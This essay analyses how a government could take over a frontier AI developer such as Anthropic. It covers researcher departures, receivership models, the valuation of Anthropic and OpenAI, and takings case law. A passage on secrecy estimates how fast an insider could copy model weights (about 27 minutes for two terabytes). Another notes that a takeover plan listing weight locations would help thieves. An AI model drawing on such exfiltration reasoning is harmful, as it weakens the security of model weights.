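The receiver couldn't seize what the researchers know. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, argues that this would make such a company hard to take over. The government can install new managers, but it can't force researchers to stay or to try their best. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so they can move straight to a rival. Many of the most important researchers are already rich and care more about the mission or the problems they work on than about another million dollars.

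In the essay's hypothetical case, the government makes Anthropic remove a model's built-in refusals of some military requests. The work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four essential people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended. Research teams have to reorganize, investors and customers lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

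The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The essay's main real-world example is Meta, which hired leading researchers for enormous pay but still hadn't caught up. That shows a good team is hard to assemble, not that an existing team would break up under a receiver. Who would leave first also depends on what the government wants. Alignment researchers might be the first to go if officials wanted safeguards removed, but they might be the most willing to stay if officials intervened to stop a dangerous model.

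Losing researchers would hardly affect a receiver who only wanted to pause training, but those who left would take their knowledge to rivals, which might then pose the same danger. A receiver who wanted to continue development could offer retention pay. Paying 300 researchers $20 million each would cost $6 billion, which is small compared with the company's value. But many researchers are also owners, and full compensation for their shares would make it easier for them to quit.

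Security rules could drive out other staff. Many researchers are foreign citizens on work visas, and they might immediately lose access to their work if the receiver classified it. The June restrictions, which barred foreign nationals from using the models, would have caused a similar problem, since a company can't easily run a model that some of its engineers aren't allowed to use.

Automation may weaken the researchers' position. All the frontier labs are trying to automate their own research, and jhallard concedes that a lab run by 15 executives would be much easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable people. On that view, the government would do better to wait for automation, but officials who believed that a model posed an imminent danger couldn't wait.

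### Whether a bridge company and a three-year limit fit

A solvent developer can pay its debts, so it doesn't need a bridge financial company to separate its business from them. A bridge might still be useful if the receiver moved the ordinary business to it and kept the dangerous model. That split would be difficult because a developer's models share code, data and staff.

A bridge company's employees don't become government employees, so it could presumably pay AI researchers what rivals pay. For most other purposes, a conservator like the one who ran the Long Beach savings association looks like a better fit, because a conservator keeps the company intact and can return it to its owners.

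Title II's 90-day ban on ending contracts would stop the cloud companies from dropping the developer, but it would do less to keep customers. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. A court could hold a customer to a contract, but the customer could still send its work to another company's model.

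The three-year limit on a receivership gives the FDIC time to sell a bank's assets at a decent price, but it would do little to protect an AI developer's owners. According to jhallard, a seized model would fall behind the leading commercial models within a quarter and could be behind what hobbyists run on their own machines within a year. Owners who got their company back after three years would find it nearly obsolete.

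Having no limit would be worse. The government put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship in September 2008, under a law that sets no deadline, and it still controls them. A limit of a few months, which a judge could extend if the danger remained, would suit a developer better than either arrangement.

### Who could do the FDIC's job

The FDIC has handled thousands of bank failures and has prepared plans for the largest banking groups. Bank failures resemble each other because every bank has deposits and loans. Nobody in government has run a frontier AI developer, and nobody could practice on small ones as the FDIC does on small banks.

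The Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories could act as receiver for a seized AI developer. They have secure computers and scientists with clearances, and private contractors already run them, but they have never served millions of customers. A rival developer would know how to do the work but would also learn its competitor's secrets. The most workable receiver is probably a small government team that supervises the developer's existing engineers, though most of those engineers would have to cooperate.

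A receiver who continued development would face a conflict of interest as well, because the government would be judging the safety of a model that it wanted to use. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this problem for a government-run project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. She takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. Her safeguards include:

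- a board of technical experts that Congress empowers to approve or block the training of new models
- pauses that either the leadership or the technical staff can start
- a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe, separate from the people who manage that risk
- a channel for dissent that has to resolve a complaint and not merely record it

She also suggests an emergency reporting system modeled on CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Her design is for people who chose to join a government project. Employees of a seized developer would not have made that choice, so they would probably use the dissent channel often.

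Congress could also require developers to prepare for a takeover, as large banks must prepare for failure. A developer's plan could list where every copy of the weights is, who can open them, which staff the company can't run without, and which older model could serve hospitals if the newest one had to stop. Such a plan would save the receiver days. It would also help a thief steal the weights, so the government would have to guard it about as closely as the weights themselves.

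Even with a plan, the receiver couldn't do its work over a weekend while the business is closed, as the FDIC does with failed banks, because customers use AI models every day.

### What secrecy would protect

Under Title II, the government notifies only the firm of its petition, because depositors and lenders could start a run if they knew about it. At an AI developer, that notice would warn insiders, who are best placed to copy or delete the model.

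An insider with the right access could copy a model quickly. A model with two trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would be a two-terabyte file, which a connection of ten gigabits a second could move in about 27 minutes. At that rate, the insider could make more than fifty copies during a 24-hour hearing.

A sealed hearing that includes the company therefore doesn't prevent copying by insiders unless a judge has already frozen the computers without warning. A freeze leaves much less to keep secret. The seal would still have some value before the freeze, because a foreign intelligence service already inside the network might hurry if it heard that officials were coming.

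Deletion is a smaller worry than copying. It would destroy evidence and a valuable asset, but if nobody had kept a copy, it would also remove the danger that justified the seizure.

Secrecy would do little to keep staff, because researchers who want to leave could resign after the takeover as easily as before it. Some might be angrier if they learned of the takeover only when officials arrived.

A developer could suffer something like a bank run. Its customers can leave at short notice while its computing bills continue for years, a little like a bank that funds long-term loans with short-term deposits. But the run would start when the public learned of the takeover and would probably last weeks or months, so one day of secrecy wouldn't prevent it. If the developer's shares were listed, sealing the court filing would stop people from trading on the news, but officials could get most of that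 benefit by filing after the market closed on a Friday.

### Break-up value or market value

A developer with $40 billion of debt might be worth $500 billion as a running business but only $120 billion if a receiver broke it up and sold the pieces. After the debt is repaid, its owners would get $80 billion if compensation were based on break-up value, compared with $460 billion at market value.

Title II's minimum recovery rule uses the break-up figure, which is reasonable for a failing firm because its owners could otherwise have expected roughly what a liquidation would pay. But the owners of a solvent developer could otherwise have kept a business worth $500 billion.

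Congress probably couldn't solve this by writing the lower figure into the law. In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), Congress had ordered the purchase of a private lock and dam and told officials not to count the company's right to collect tolls. The Supreme Court held that Congress could decide what to take but not how much compensation was just. If a law capped the owners' payment at $80 billion, they would likely claim the other $380 billion from the government.

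The break-up measure could leave the owners even less. If the receiver canceled the developer's cloud contracts and the suppliers proved $80 billion in direct losses, nothing would remain for shareholders.

Title II also has no source of money for such a payment. The FDIC recovers its costs from the seized firm and then from other financial companies, so under a copy of the law, rival AI developers would pay for the purchase of a competitor. The Treasury would more likely pay. The $460 billion in this example is about two-thirds of what Congress authorized for the whole financial rescue in 2008.

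### What the leading developers are worth

The real figures are larger. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and the prices in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) imply that it has about 18 billion shares. The stock closed at $119.68 on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). OpenAI is still private. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) gives the valuation that investors reportedly agreed to in early November.

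| Developer | Date and basis | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 November, offering price of $83 | $1.5 trillion (calculated) |
| Anthropic | 19 November, opening trade at $111.50 | $2.01 trillion |
| Anthropic | 19 November, close at $97.17 | $1.75 trillion |
| Anthropic | 3 December, close at $119.68 | $2.16 trillion (calculated) |
| OpenAI | Early November, private funding round | $1.25 trillion |

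Share prices already account for a company's debts, so a court wouldn't subtract them again, but it would have to choose which day's price to use. Duprey (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* that Anthropic's shares had fallen below the offering price by 24 November. Nine days later, the company was worth over $650 billion more, an increase larger than the total value of the developer in the example above.

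Courts normally value property on the day the government takes it, so officials could wait to seize a developer until its share price fell. Congress could reduce this problem by basing payment on the average price over the previous month or two. Google DeepMind would need a different method because it is part of Alphabet and has no share price of its own.

### Whether the danger lowers the price

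The government could argue that a model too dangerous to release has little lawful value. That argument has some support in *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), where the Supreme Court held that the wartime price ceiling was fair compensation for pepper the Army had requisitioned, although the owner wanted more than three times as much. Owners can't demand more from the government than a valid law lets them charge anyone else.

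Suppose the example company would be worth $600 billion if it could keep selling its best model and $200 billion if a lawful order banned it. Investors who think a ban has a 25% chance will value the company at $500 billion. If the government imposes a valid ban before the seizure, the value falls to $200 billion and the owners receive $160 billion after debts. But if there is no ban, a court that started from $500 billion and made a further deduction for the danger would count the same risk twice, because the $500 billion already reflects the chance of a ban.

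Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the company also warned there that government actions could reduce its revenue. These warnings suggest that the market price already reflects these risks, at least roughly.

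Political risk has not stopped Anthropic's valuation from rising. In jhallard's thought experiment, public fights with the government and the loss of senior researchers together lower a lab's valuation and make it hard to raise money. Roytburg asked in June whether a valuation of nearly $1 trillion fully reflected the government's ability to switch off Anthropic's main product. The valuation has roughly doubled since then, even though the company lost in the D.C. Circuit in September. Its fast growth may have outweighed investors' worries, and nobody had tried to take the company from them.

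The government couldn't reduce the owners' compensation by threatening a seizure. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court said that compensation must ignore any fall in value caused by the government's plan to take the property. The government and the owners would therefore argue about whether an order restricting the model was regulation or the first step of the takeover.

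What officials did with the model after seizing it would also affect the owners' claim to payment. If they destroyed the weights, they could cite a long line of cases, including the Chicago poultry case, that let governments destroy dangerous property without payment. They would have a hard time arguing that the model was worthless if they kept using it.

### Buying control without buying the company

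The government might avoid most of the cost by taking only the shares that carry control. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) first considers a simpler version, in which officials buy 51% of the ordinary shares and replace the board. For the example company, that would cost about $235 billion instead of $460 billion.

At Anthropic, the government could take even less, just two special shares. One, held by a trust, carries the right to appoint a majority of the board. The other, held by a company for the founders, carries 50.1% of the votes. Neither has a claim on Anthropic's profits or assets. Porcaro thinks the government would owe some compensation for the two shares, because control of Anthropic is worth something, but that it might be far less than the company's target valuation at the time, $1.4 trillion. OpenAI has a similar weak point, since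 a nonprofit with 26% of its stock appoints the whole board.

*Boston Chamber of Commerce v. Boston* (1910) supports the low figure. The Supreme Court said in that case that compensation depends on what the owner has lost, not on what the taker has gained, and the trust would lose a share that it couldn't turn into cash.

The other shareholders pose a difficulty because they would keep their shares while the government decided what happened to the business. Porcaro thinks they may have a weak claim, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose directors may put its mission ahead of profit, and the prospectus warns that the trust may act against shareholders' interests. He also says their case would be easier if the government shut the company down, which officials worried about a dangerous model might do. The discount therefore looks most open to challenge when a seizure is easiest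 to justify.

### A takeover that ends

A temporary takeover would cost less than a purchase, but the savings may be smaller than the takeover's length suggests. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner deserved a fair rent and payment for any lasting loss of customers, since the company couldn't serve them while the Army had its plant.

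Suppose the example developer earns $20 billion a year and the government runs it for six months. A rent based on profit would be about $10 billion. If customers left because of the takeover and the business was worth $420 billion when returned, $80 billion less than before, the owners could also claim that loss, which would make up most of the cost. It is less clear that a court would compensate the owners for losing researchers who resigned, because the researchers were always free to leave.

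The government owes less for closing a business than for running one. In 1943 it took over the country's coal mines to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Supreme Court made it pay $2,241 for one mine's losses under government control. But when wartime officials ordered gold mines to close so that the miners would do more urgent work, the Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the owners were entitled to nothing, because the government had never taken possession.

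An order to stop training or using a model resembles the gold mine case, while appointing a receiver to run the developer resembles the coal mine case. Stationing officials in the data centers would fall somewhere between the two. The government would therefore save a great deal of money by freezing a dangerous model instead of taking over its developer, provided the managers obeyed.
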